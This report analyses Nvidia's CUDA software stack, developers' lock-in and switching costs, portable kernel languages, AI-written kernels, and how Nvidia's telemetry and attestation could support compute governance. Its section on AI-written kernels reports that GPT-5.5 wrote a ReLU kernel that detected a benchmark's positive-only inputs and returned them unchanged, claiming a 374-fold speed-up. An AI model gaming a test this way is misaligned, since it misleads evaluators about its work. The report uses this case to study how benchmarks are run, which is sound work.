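# AI Software Lock-In and Compute Governance

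## What is the AI software stack, and why does it matter to compute governance?

An AI software stack is the set of programs between a developer's code and the accelerator that runs it, a chip designed for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common accelerators, and others include Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. Most developers write Python in a framework, a high-level toolkit such as PyTorch or JAX, and lower layers turn their code into machine instructions. On Nvidia's hardware, most of those lower layers belong to CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary platform for programming its GPUs. *Stack battles* (2026), an analysis from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, calls CUDA the de facto standard for AI development and reports that Nvidia accounts for roughly half of the world's installed AI chips and as much as two thirds of the installed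 computing capacity.

Compute governance is the attempt to steer AI development by controlling or observing the computing power it needs. Most thinking about it focuses on chips, but a chip needs software to be useful, and one company supplies the software closest to the hardware for a large share of the world's accelerators.

### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the chip

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. In PyTorch, a developer multiplies two matrices, A and B, by writing `C = A @ B`. Suppose A and B are already in the memory of an Nvidia GPU.

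That line does not specify any hardware. PyTorch holds several kernels for the same operation, a kernel being a small program that carries out one operation on an accelerator, and a component called the dispatcher chooses among them. Orenstein (2026), in *How Does the Dispatcher Work?*, explains the choice. Every tensor (PyTorch's word for an array of numbers) carries a set of keys, such as CPU or CUDA, that mark what applies to it. The dispatcher works out

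active keys = (keys of the tensors ∪ keys the context has switched on) − keys already handled

and runs the highest-ranking one. The high-ranking keys have nothing to do with hardware. One of them, autocast, converts the inputs of a matrix multiplication to a 16-bit format, in which the operation runs faster, and then sends the call round again with its own key masked. Eventually a hardware key comes up, and a table that maps each pair of operation and key to a function supplies the CUDA version. A new accelerator needs its own entries in that table. The full set is large: PyTorch's guide for new accelerators counts over 3,500 built-in operators, variants included.

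For a matrix multiplication, the CUDA entry calls a mathematical library to do the arithmetic. PyTorch's *torch.backends* (2020) lists the default as cuBLAS, Nvidia's collection of linear algebra routines. A user can change the library with one setting, but the only alternative listed for an Nvidia GPU is cuBLASLt, which is also Nvidia's. The remaining option works only with ROCm, the software platform of the rival chipmaker AMD.

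Nvidia ships cuBLAS already compiled, but developers who write their own kernels must compile them. Nvidia's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* describes the steps. The compiler first turns C++ into PTX, an instruction set for an abstract processor. A second program, ptxas, then turns PTX into binary code for a particular generation of GPU. Binary code for one major generation will not load on the next, but the driver can translate PTX for a new chip when the program runs. An application compiled in 2018 can therefore run on a GPU from 2025.

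Because Nvidia publishes the PTX specification, outsiders can write compilers that produce it. The best known is Triton, an open-source language from OpenAI for writing kernels in Python. PyTorch's walk-through of Triton follows a kernel through three intermediate forms, all based on open compiler projects, before it becomes PTX and then Nvidia binary code. Triton can also produce code for AMD's chips. On Nvidia's chips, the open part of the process ends at PTX, because ptxas, which translates PTX into binary code, is "a fully proprietary compiler", according to *PTXAS v13.0*, an outsider's attempt to document the program by reverse-engineering its binary. In December 2025, Nvidia released a newer intermediate format, a counterpart to PTX, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as Gülen (2025) reported in *NVIDIA open sources CUDA Tile IR on GitHub*. Translating that format into machine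 code still requires Nvidia's own compiler, tileiras.

Once a kernel is available, the CUDA runtime reserves memory on the GPU and queues the work. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the accelerator, passes the queue to the device. Nvidia has opened part of the driver software too. Legenvre and Autio, two innovation scholars, describe how the company published the source code of its Linux kernel modules (here "kernel" means the core of the operating system) but kept control of the core CUDA platform. They interpret this as a way to win over supercomputing centres, which prefer open software, without making them independent of Nvidia.

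The last layer is firmware, low-level software that runs on the accelerator. The chip's maker usually signs it cryptographically, and the chip checks the signature and rejects any version without one. The hardware then splits the matrices into blocks, thousands of threads multiply them at once, and the GPU stores the result, C, in its memory.

| Layer on an Nvidia system | Who controls it | Code | Could a user replace it? |
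| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Framework (PyTorch) | Its maintainers, within a foundation | Open | Yes, for instance with JAX, at the price of rewriting the model code |
| Mathematical library (cuBLAS) | Nvidia | Closed | Yes, one operation at a time; matching its speed is the hard part |
| Compiler, down to PTX | Nvidia, or open projects such as Triton | Mixed | Yes |
| Compiler, from PTX to binary (ptxas) | Nvidia | Closed | Only by reconstructing how the chip encodes its instructions |
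| Runtime and driver | Nvidia | Closed, apart from the Linux kernel modules | In part |
| Firmware | Nvidia | Closed and usually signed | No, where the chip checks the signature |
| Accelerator | Nvidia | Closed design | Only by buying or renting another maker's chip |

The lower layers of the stack are less open than the upper ones. A developer can read and change every line of the dispatcher, but the multiplication still passes through a compiler, a driver and firmware that only Nvidia can fully inspect. An open framework makes it easier to move a model to other hardware, but it does little to loosen Nvidia's control of the software that runs on Nvidia hardware.

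### How one company came to own the lower layers

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 as a tool for scientific computing, when people bought GPUs mainly to play games. McMahon, in *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?*, describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers wanted hardware to test on, customers wanted software to run, and neither group would commit first. Nvidia's gaming cards solved the hardware half of the problem because millions of people already owned one. The company gave CUDA away without publishing the source, and its engineers helped scientists move their algorithms over. Lattner (2025), in *How did CUDA succeed?*, emphasizes Nvidia's decision to keep GPUs compatible from one generation to the next, which let a student learn on a cheap desktop card and later run the same code on expensive hardware. (Lattner's company, Modular, sells a competing platform, though this point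 favors Nvidia.) Nvidia benefited in 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used two GeForce GTX 580 gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. Developers then built the TensorFlow and PyTorch frameworks on this existing platform, and Nvidia tuned its libraries for both. Anyone who leaves CUDA now has to rewrite code and use less mature libraries.

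### Who governs PyTorch

PyTorch began at Meta in 2016. In September 2022 the company handed it to a new PyTorch Foundation within the nonprofit Linux Foundation. Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022) promised open decisions by a diverse board, whose members include AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia. Huawei joined in October 2023. Four years earlier, the US government had put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. McMahon reports that the existing top-tier members approved Huawei unanimously. The PyTorch Foundation (2023) gave Fred Li, the head of Huawei's computing open source team, a seat on the Governing Board, which lets Huawei help set the foundation's policies, bylaws and technical direction. In September 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's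 *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026), Alibaba Cloud and the Chinese chip designer Cambricon each received a seat on the board and another on the Technical Advisory Council, which coordinates the foundation's projects. Membership at that level costs $350,000 a year.

A board seat gives a company limited power over PyTorch's code. PyTorch's governance rules separate business decisions from technical ones so that no company can "buy their way into" the technical decisions. Maintainers, who approve changes to the code, hold their positions as individuals and not as representatives of their employers. A group of core maintainers can veto the other maintainers' decisions, and a lead core maintainer settles disagreements within that group. PyTorch's list of maintainers (2019, updated April 2026) names Soumith Chintala as lead core maintainer, and three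 quarters of the core maintainers could vote him out.

These rules are in some tension with how the PyTorch Foundation promotes membership. Its membership page offers companies the chance to "influence technical priorities, approaches, and code", and top-tier members do vote on which projects the foundation accepts. But a company that wants to influence PyTorch itself would probably do best to employ engineers good enough to become maintainers, which the rules allow but do not guarantee. PyTorch also kept at least one tie to Meta after the handover. Under the rules as of version 2.1, the final step of merging a change ran on Facebook infrastructure, and only Facebook employees could trigger it.

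For anyone hoping to use PyTorch as leverage, its licence matters more than who sits on the PyTorch Foundation's board. The three-clause BSD licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code, so Huawei could keep using the framework even if the foundation expelled it and took away its vote.

### What makes chips governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the standard case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that computing power is easier to govern than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms, because it has four properties.

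Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a large data centre, and a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. It is excludable because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting the power. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and multiply by their known speed. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia has held over 90% of the market for data centre GPU design.

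Sastry and colleagues argue that these properties could let a government see who is building advanced AI, influence who gets the means to build it, and enforce rules. For example, they discuss an international registry of chips and a requirement that cloud companies report very large training runs.

Governments already act on the same logic through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs most of them. Its rule of 7 October 2022 barred sales of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment and software needed to make advanced chips. BIS revised the rule a year later. The controls targeted data centre hardware and mostly did not restrict consumer products such as gaming cards.

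### The same four properties, applied to software

Software such as CUDA falls between two of the categories that Sastry and colleagues use. They count the software that accompanies hardware as part of computing power, which they rate high on all four properties. But CUDA can be copied like any other code, so it also resembles algorithms, the category that covers the source code of AI models. They rate algorithms low on detectability and excludability and medium on the other two properties.

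Software's weakest point as a target for governance is that it is hard to detect. An installed copy of CUDA takes up some disk space, gives off no heat of its own, and looks the same on a student's desktop as in a cluster training a frontier model. An observer can find it only through the machine it runs on or its communication with its developer.

Software is also hard to count usefully. Ten chips do ten times the work of one, but a single copy of a program can be installed on one server or a thousand. Legenvre and Autio put the number of CUDA developers at over four million, which indicates how widespread the skill is but doesn't help a regulator estimate how much training anyone is doing.

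Excludability is harder to judge because it varies by layer. Open software such as PyTorch cannot be recalled once it is released. The precedent is RSA, an encryption algorithm that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Closed software is also easy to pass on, since a compiled file can be copied as easily as source code, and *PTXAS v13.0* shows that determined outsiders can work out much of what is inside. But a new generation of GPU needs a driver and a compiler that support its instruction set, so a supplier who cannot recall old versions can still withhold new ones. Signed firmware gives the supplier more control, because the chip accepts only versions issued by the holder of the signing key. In both cases, the supplier can exclude users because the software is tied to a physical chip.

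The closed layers are as concentrated as the chips, with one company supplying all of them. PyTorch is also dominant, but concentration helps an overseer only if the supplier can refuse someone, and PyTorch's BSD licence removes that ability.

Software is therefore a poor substitute for chips as a target of governance, but governing it might complement governing chips. Sastry and colleagues concede that locating a data centre does not reveal which models run there. That information passes through the closed layers of the software stack, because every multiplication on an Nvidia GPU goes through Nvidia's driver.

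The first of two claims to be tested is that dependence on one supplier's software gives governments, the supplier or AI developers a usable point of oversight, where they can monitor what chips are doing or withhold what the chips need. The second is that using this point of oversight destroys it, because those subject to it build systems that the overseer cannot reach. Huawei already has CANN, its own counterpart to CUDA, and an adapter that connects CANN to PyTorch. The debate over whether controls cause such efforts began with the chip controls themselves. By early 2024, some critics feared that the controls were speeding up China's progress towards an independent supply of AI chips, and others replied that China had been working towards one long before October 2022.

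## What keeps developers on Nvidia's software, and how hard is it to leave?

Dependence on CUDA gives an overseer leverage only over people who can't easily do without it. Economists call customers locked in when leaving a product would cost them more than a rival's advantages are worth, and AI developers vary a lot in how locked in they are. A university group with twenty GPUs would save very little by moving to another chip. By contrast, Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models partly on more than a million Amazon chips that don't use CUDA.

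### What holds developers in place

The most obvious obstacle is existing code. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a Meta paper about software that writes kernels automatically, describes the work involved in supporting several kinds of chip. Meta ranks ads with models that run on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own accelerator, MTIA. Each platform needs its own versions of thousands of kernels, and an expert takes two to eight weeks to optimise each version.

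A port that is 95% finished may be of little use, because a missing kernel can be worse than a slow one. Meta's ad models put raw data through more than 200 kinds of preprocessing before the neural network starts. If the accelerator lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta has to do the preprocessing on separate servers with ordinary processors. The extra trip across the network uses 10 to 20 of the fewer than 100 milliseconds available.

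Tuned libraries such as cuBLAS are hard to replace because a replacement has to be fast as well as correct. Nvidia's engineers retune the libraries for each generation of chip, and the company spreads that cost over very many customers. A smaller rival has to do much the same work for fewer customers.

To switch to a different chip, the four million CUDA developers that Legenvre and Autio count would also have to relearn how to arrange data and threads. These developers answer each other's questions, so a programmer with an obscure CUDA error can often find another developer's fix, while the user of a newer platform may have to wait for the vendor. Researchers also mostly use Nvidia's chips. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an investment firm compiles, counts the research papers that mention each maker's chips. It found 242 for the start-up Cerebras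 and 33 for China's Cambricon, far fewer than for Nvidia, and papers on start-up chips often had an author from the chip company.

New features tend to arrive on Nvidia first because researchers publish their methods with code for the hardware they have. FlashAttention, a much faster way to compute a central step of modern language models, came out in 2022 as CUDA code, and users of other chips had to wait for someone to port it.

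Networking matters mainly to the largest users, whose training runs spread one model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Nvidia sells the NVLink connections between GPUs in a rack, the InfiniBand equipment between racks, and a library, NCCL, that organises the traffic over both. A rival chip that matches Nvidia's on its own can still perform worse in a cluster. AMD has responded by selling whole racks. Its Helios system combines 72 GPUs with AMD's own processors and networking.

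Staying with Nvidia also takes work. Old CUDA code will usually run on a new Nvidia chip, but it may not run well. *KernelEvolve* describes how the Hopper generation introduced a new unit for moving data and a new way of grouping threads, and developers had to restructure their kernels to benefit. The extra work of switching is therefore the work of porting to the rival's chip minus the rewriting the developer would otherwise have done for the next Nvidia chip.

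### Network effects and switching costs

These obstacles include switching costs, which a developer would face even as the only person using CUDA, and network effects, which exist because so many people use it. Economists treat the two separately.

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the theory of network effects in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). In their model, a buyer's gain from a product is

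r + v(n) − p

where r is what the product would be worth with no other users, v(n) is the extra value that comes from an expected n users, and p is the price. With telephones, the extra value is direct, because there are more people to call. With chips it is mostly indirect. More users attract more people to write libraries, tutorials and model code, and everyone who owns the chip benefits. If AMD's chip and Nvidia's have the same r, AMD can win a buyer only with a discount larger than the difference between the two values of v(n).

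The n in the formula is an expectation, since buyers have to commit before they know what others will do. Katz and Shapiro show that this allows more than one stable outcome. If everyone expects CUDA to dominate, buying Nvidia is sensible and the expectation comes true, but the same could happen with a rival. They also found that firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility, while firms with small ones tend to favour it. Nvidia's closed CUDA and AMD's largely open ROCm fit this pattern fairly well.

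Switching costs tie a buyer to its own earlier choices. A company that has written a thousand CUDA kernels would lose that investment by leaving, even if AMD had as many users as Nvidia. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a survey by Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer, describes how sellers compete hard for uncommitted customers, often with very low introductory prices, and earn the money back once those customers are committed. Nvidia gave CUDA away and made its profit on chips. AMD has to attract customers already committed to someone else. In July 2026, AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as part of a deal in which Anthropic will deploy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. AMD gets shares in return, but the investment also works as a payment for switching.

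### When does a cheaper chip pay?

An invented example shows how the costs interact. Suppose a company needs the output of 10,000 Nvidia chips at $30,000 each, a purchase of $300 million. A rival's chip costs 30% less, or $21,000, but does only 80% of the work. The company needs 10,000 ÷ 0.8 = 12,500 of them, which cost $262.5 million. It saves $37.5 million on hardware, so moving pays only if porting costs less than that. In general,

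largest porting cost worth paying = N × P × (1 − (1 − d) ÷ w)

where N is the number of Nvidia chips, P their price, d the rival's discount and w the share of an Nvidia chip's work that the rival's chip does.

| Case | Cost with Nvidia | Cost of equal output with the rival | Largest porting cost worth paying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival does 80% of the work | $300 million | $262.5 million | $37.5 million |
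| Better software raises this to 90% | $300 million | $233.3 million | $66.7 million |
| Poor software lowers it to 70% | $300 million | $300 million | Nothing |
| 80% of the work, ten times as many chips | $3 billion | $2.625 billion | $375 million |

Software affects this calculation through both the cost of porting and w. If a rival's libraries waste 30% of its chip's potential, the rival has no price advantage left, even for a customer who could port for free.

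Meta's figure of two to eight weeks per kernel allows a rough estimate of the cost of porting. A hypothetical company with 1,000 kernels to port, and experts who cost $10,000 a week, would spend $50 million at five weeks per kernel. If the company would leave Nvidia only when porting costs less than $37.5 million, or 3.75 weeks per kernel, it would stay. If better tools cut the average to one week, including the time to check the results, porting would cost $10 million and the company would switch.

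Delay can matter as much as wages. If the rival's $262.5 million cluster has a useful life of four years, leaving it idle for six months while engineers finish porting the software wastes about $33 million, which is most of the saving.

The last row of the table explains much of what has happened in the industry. The cost of porting depends on how much code a company has, not how many chips it buys, so a company that buys ten times as many chips saves ten times as much for roughly the same porting work. One would therefore expect the largest buyers to leave first and small ones to stay, even though the small ones have less code to move.

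An embargo changes the problem because the $300 million option disappears. Suppose porting costs $100 million. A company that is free to choose stays with Nvidia. A company under embargo has to compare the rival's chips plus porting, $362.5 million in all, with having no new chips, and it will pay if the computing is worth more than that. The porting cost still hurts, but it no longer protects Nvidia. It is also a cost that the company mostly pays once. If the embargo ends later, the company can stay with the rival for $262.5 million or go back to Nvidia for $300 million. An embargo on a whole country also pushes many buyers to move at the same time, so they can share libraries and fixes, and this solves part of the coordination problem that Katz and Shapiro describe. (In practice some buyers will smuggle chips or rent them abroad, which keeps the old option partly alive.)

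### How far the leading US labs have moved

Nvidia's market share depends on what one counts. Sastry and colleagues put it at over 90% for the design of data centre GPUs, a category that excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Bruegel counts all installed AI chips and estimates that Nvidia accounts for about half of the chips and up to two thirds of the computing capacity. Bruegel's figures imply that the average Nvidia chip has up to twice the capacity of the average chip from other companies.

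These are estimates, as are most figures in this area. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a widely used set, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains the method. Epoch AI estimates chip sales, then assigns the chips to owners using financial filings, analysts' reports and its own study of data centres. It warns that most chip sales are undisclosed and that many of its figures are quite uncertain. It estimates that Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025 because of its TPUs. It also estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total, up from 63% in early 2024. Ownership is therefore concentrating in the kind of company that can most easily afford to port its software.

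Google has gone furthest. It has designed TPUs for its own use for about a decade and trained its Gemini models on them. Anthropic is the more informative case because it started without a chip of its own. It uses Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from both Nvidia and AMD. In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using over one million Trainium2 chips and committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon's technology. Using Trainium required its engineers to work close to the hardware. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic described writing low-level kernels for Trainium and contributing to Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA.

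*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, based on the company's filing for its stock market listing, that Anthropic built its own software layer to spread work over the four kinds of chip, and that this took "years of significant investment". Even a very expensive porting effort would be a small share of the company's total commitments of $542 billion to $567 billion.

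OpenAI and Meta are moving towards AMD, but much of the hardware has yet to be deployed. AMD (2025) announced that OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, and according to AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), the first were due online in the fourth quarter of 2026. Meta has a deal with AMD for up to 6 gigawatts, starting with a GPU customised for Meta's work. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026) reports that Microsoft is installing AMD's Helios racks in its cloud.

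The table combines these moves with the median estimates of computing use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Computing use is given in Nvidia H100 equivalents for all types of chip.

| Lab | Computing used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Chips from makers other than Nvidia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | AMD GPUs, first gigawatt due from late 2026 |
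| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google TPUs, in use |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Trainium, TPUs and AMD GPUs, in use; up to 2 gigawatts more from AMD, starting in 2027 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | MTIA and AMD GPUs, in use for Meta's ads; up to 6 gigawatts more from AMD |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Few; the company built its data centres around Nvidia GPUs |

Anthropic still uses Nvidia's chips. Between May and October 2026, it signed deals worth up to $120.5 billion for computing from SpaceX, all of it on Nvidia GPUs, according to Forlini. But Anthropic could now keep operating, with less capacity, if Nvidia's chips or software became unavailable, which weakens any threat to withhold them.

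Anthropic has also taken on new dependencies. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing commits the company to minimum payments to its three cloud suppliers, whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon is due about $110 billion, Google about $121 billion and Microsoft about $45 billion. All three sell competing AI products, and Anthropic warns in the filing that they could put their own computing needs first. A US regulator would now need the cooperation of all these American suppliers to cover what it might once have covered through Nvidia alone.

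### ROCm and the translation tools

A developer who lacks the resources for Anthropic's approach will probably look first at ROCm, which AMD designed to resemble CUDA. Its programming language, HIP, mostly renames CUDA's functions. For example, `cudaMalloc`, the CUDA command for reserving memory, becomes `hipMalloc`. PyTorch uses the same "cuda" commands on AMD chips, so many PyTorch programs run there unchanged. According to AMD, PyTorch and the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang work on its newest GPUs.

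AMD also claims that Helios produces up to 30% more output per dollar than Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. At the full 30%, the $300 million of computing in the example would cost about $231 million, a better offer than the imaginary rival's. But the figure is AMD's own estimate, for a single model and at projected prices.

Programs that call CUDA directly need translation to run on another maker's GPUs. AMD's HIPIFY tool rewrites CUDA source code as HIP. SCALE, from the British company Spectral Compute, compiles unmodified CUDA source code for AMD chips. ZLUDA, an open-source project that Andrzej Janik started, works on programs that are already compiled. It intercepts their calls to Nvidia's software and translates their PTX code for another maker's GPU.

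Nvidia's CUDA licence is aimed at the kind of translation ZLUDA does. It forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble the output of Nvidia's development tools in order to translate it for a non-Nvidia platform. The restriction covers only compiled output, so developers who own their source code can still recompile it with HIPIFY or SCALE. It matters most to people who have someone else's program without the source code. It is uncertain how far the clause binds anyone in Europe, because EU law voids contract terms that prohibit decompiling where this is indispensable for making programs work together. ZLUDA's worst setback came from AMD, which had paid for its development and then stopped. In August 2024 Janik withdrew the published code at AMD's request. He later rebuilt the project from an older version with a new backer.

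Katz and Shapiro would call such a tool an adapter, which a small firm can build without the large firm's consent. Its weakness is that the translated code can run slowly. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's data centre GPUs in groups of 64, so a kernel written for groups of 32 may waste part of an AMD chip. *KernelEvolve* goes further, arguing that a move between platforms requires restructuring the algorithm as well as translating the syntax. In the example, translation makes porting cheap but risks lowering w, and a low enough w removes the reason to move.

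### Portable kernel languages

Developers can also avoid writing CUDA in the first place by using a language such as Triton. Instead of specifying what each thread does, as in CUDA, the programmer describes operations on blocks of a matrix, called tiles, and the compiler works out the threads and much of the memory handling for each chip. *KernelEvolve* shows the same Triton source compiling to machine code for Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's MTIA chips. OpenAI is using Triton with ROCm to prepare its models for AMD's hardware.

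TileLang, which researchers at Peking University and elsewhere released in 2025, also works with tiles but gives the programmer more control over where data is stored and how the chip overlaps its tasks. It can target Nvidia and AMD GPUs. Developers have also extended it to Huawei's Ascend, and DeepSeek's tools for that chip use the extension.

*KernelEvolve* reports that Meta has over 8,000 Triton kernels, more than it has in CUDA, and that its Triton collection is growing quickly while its CUDA collection stagnates. This is probably the best evidence that a large developer can move most of its new kernel work off CUDA. Meta is unusual, though, because it designs its own chip and needs portability more than most Nvidia customers.

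Portable code also needs tuning for each chip. The tile size that suits one chip's memory can be wrong for another's, so a Triton kernel that runs correctly on every chip may still be fast on only one. There are also now several languages like Triton. Meta uses at least five programming models for kernels, and the paper treats this fragmentation as a separate problem.

### Kernels written by AI

If AI models could write good kernels for any chip, porting would take much less work. The usual test is KernelBench, which Anne Ouyang and colleagues at Stanford introduced in February 2025. A model is given 250 pieces of PyTorch code, from single operations to complete neural networks, and has to write a faster kernel for each. At the time, the best models matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the problems. Later reported results were much better, and in some of them models comfortably beat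 PyTorch.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that much of the apparent gain came from how people ran the test. They gave seven leading models five attempts at each problem on an Nvidia H200 and kept the fastest correct kernel. Under the usual rules, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, averaged 1.43 times PyTorch's speed. The researchers then switched on a faster mode for matrix multiplication in PyTorch, which any user can do with one line of code, and checked each kernel on inputs the model had not seen, including negative numbers. With both changes, GPT-5.5's average fell to 0.88 times PyTorch's speed.

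The hidden inputs revealed some outright cheating. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The standard test used only positive inputs, so GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that detected the test and returned its input unchanged, for a reported speed-up of 374 times.

The models wrote correct code more reliably than fast code. GPT-5.5 solved between 96% and 99% of the problems at each of the three levels of difficulty, even under the stricter rules. Its code ran faster than PyTorch on 52% of the single operations, 65% of the short chains of operations and 32% of the complete networks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 99% of the chains but averaged only 0.65 times PyTorch's speed on them. These results are more encouraging for porting than the headline number suggests, because PyTorch on an Nvidia GPU calls libraries that Nvidia has tuned for years. A new chip may have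 nothing comparable, so a correct kernel at 88% of that standard would be a good start. The models also couldn't run their code and revise it, which engineers and AI agents normally do, and newer models have appeared since the tests in May 2026.

Other tests give much lower scores. *KernelBenchX* (2026) compared five methods on six Nvidia GPUs, and the best method produced correct kernels 30.7% of the time. Another method's code compiled in 64.2% of cases but gave the right answer in 10.8%. The tasks and scoring differ from those of Zhang and colleagues, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they show how much a claim about "correct kernels" depends on the test.

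The strongest evidence from chips other than Nvidia's comes from *KernelEvolve*. The paper describes a Meta system that writes candidate kernels, runs and measures them, and develops the promising ones further, using a store of documents about each chip. These documents are essential for MTIA, Meta's own chip, because public training data contains little or nothing about it. Meta tested 160 PyTorch operators on three platforms, and all 480 combinations gave correct results. The team also reports that development time fell from weeks to hours and that some production kernels ran up to 17 times faster than PyTorch.

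The figure of seventeen times is the best case, not the average. PyTorch has more than 3,500 operators, counting all their variants, so 160 is under 5% of them. The system also passed all 250 KernelBench problems, but a perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than it used to be, given what Zhang and colleagues found. Meta's use of the kernels in its ad business is better evidence, because a wrong or slow kernel there costs money.

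AMD is counting on the same method. Under its agreement with Anthropic, engineers will use Claude to speed up the development of ROCm, and a new AMD service called ROCm.ai helps coding agents work with its chips. But Nvidia's customers can also use AI to write kernels, and the models were trained on far more CUDA than code for rival platforms. AI will narrow the gap between platforms only if it helps the weaker ones more. That seems likely for kernels they lack entirely, but less certain for highly tuned ones.

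Chinese developers are also using AI to write and speed up kernels for Huawei's chips. *AscendCraft* (2026) generates kernels for an Ascend 910B2 by having a model write them in a simpler language and then converting the result. *AscendGYM* (2026), from a research institute in Shenzhen, tests how well agents speed up 48 existing Ascend kernels on data from real training and inference jobs, and weighs the improvement against the cost of running the agent. *CANN Bench* (2026), whose contact author is at Huawei, is intended as a shared benchmark for kernels that AI writes for CANN. Agents improve their kernels by running them and reading the results, so Huawei can benefit from a good benchmark even while agents still do badly on it.

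## What can a supplier's software reveal about where chips are and what they do?

Customers who stay with Nvidia run its software on every machine, and some of that software can report back. The main example is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that data centres use to monitor their Nvidia chips. It can identify the chips, give a location for them and measure how heavily they are used, but it does not report which model they are training or running. It covers only machines where the operator has installed it, so it is much better at documenting the chips of honest customers than at finding smuggled ones.

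### What Fleet Intelligence collects

An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that holds GPUs. The agent takes readings through Nvidia's management tools and sends them to a service that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can view every site on one dashboard. In a May 2026 technical post, Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it can't change a machine's settings. The company publishes the agent's source code so customers can check what it sends.

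NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the readings and gives a reason for each. Some describe the machine, such as each GPU's serial number, the versions of its driver, CUDA and firmware, and the server's public IP address. Others change from moment to moment, such as power draw, temperature, memory use, errors, traffic over the NVLink connections between GPUs, and the share of time the chip's tensor cores (the units that multiply matrices) are active.

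Nearly all the stated reasons for collecting this data concern maintenance. A high temperature may mean poor cooling, and the serial number helps with warranty claims. But an export official could use the same data to check whether a GPU that Nvidia sold to a Malaysian company is still reporting from Malaysia.

The dashboard shows when each machine last made contact, so a chip that someone unplugs and ships to another country would first appear as a gap in contact. Broken machines and machines under repair leave the same gap. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were offline on a typical day (an invented figure), an inspector would have 1,000 to account for. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, an operator can set the service to drop machines that have been offline for some time, but they still appear in inventory reports.

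### How a chip proves its identity

A dishonest operator could alter an ordinary program to report any serial number. Attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity or the software it is running, makes this harder. It depends on a secret key that Nvidia builds into the chip during manufacturing. Nvidia issues a certificate for the key, which lets others confirm that a signature comes from a real Nvidia GPU.

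For each check, the agent requests measurements from the GPU. These are digital fingerprints of its firmware and configuration, which the GPU signs with its key. The agent sends the signed measurements to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. The service compares them with reference values that Nvidia generated when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. In attestation systems, the checker generally also sends a new random number for the device to sign, so that nobody can pass by replaying an old response. Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily or whenever the operator requests it.

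Passing attestation shows that a chip is genuine and runs Nvidia's own firmware, but not where the chip is or what model it is running. Location checks still need attestation, because a location is of little use unless the inspector knows which chip it belongs to.

Outsiders can take over only part of this process. Intel Trust Authority, a verification service from one of Nvidia's competitors, can examine a GPU's evidence with its own copy of the verifier. But as Intel explains, it still gets the reference values and certificate status from Nvidia. A government that wanted an independent check would therefore have to trust Nvidia for the information the check depends on.

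Fleet Intelligence monitors several generations of chips, going back to the A100 of 2020, but it offers attestation only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That excludes many chips now in use. The service can collect an H100's serial number, for example, but can't verify it. Operators can request an inventory report with Nvidia's digital signature, which lets an auditor detect later edits but not a serial number that was already false when the agent sent it.

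### How response times limit where a chip can be

The simplest evidence of location is the public IP address, which commercial databases match to a place. This evidence is weak because people can easily disguise an address by relaying their traffic through another location, as Krishnan, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*.

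The time a chip takes to answer a message is harder to fake. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre. Suppose a server at a known location sends the chip a message and receives a signed reply after t milliseconds. The signal has travelled there and back, so the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ 200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t kilometres

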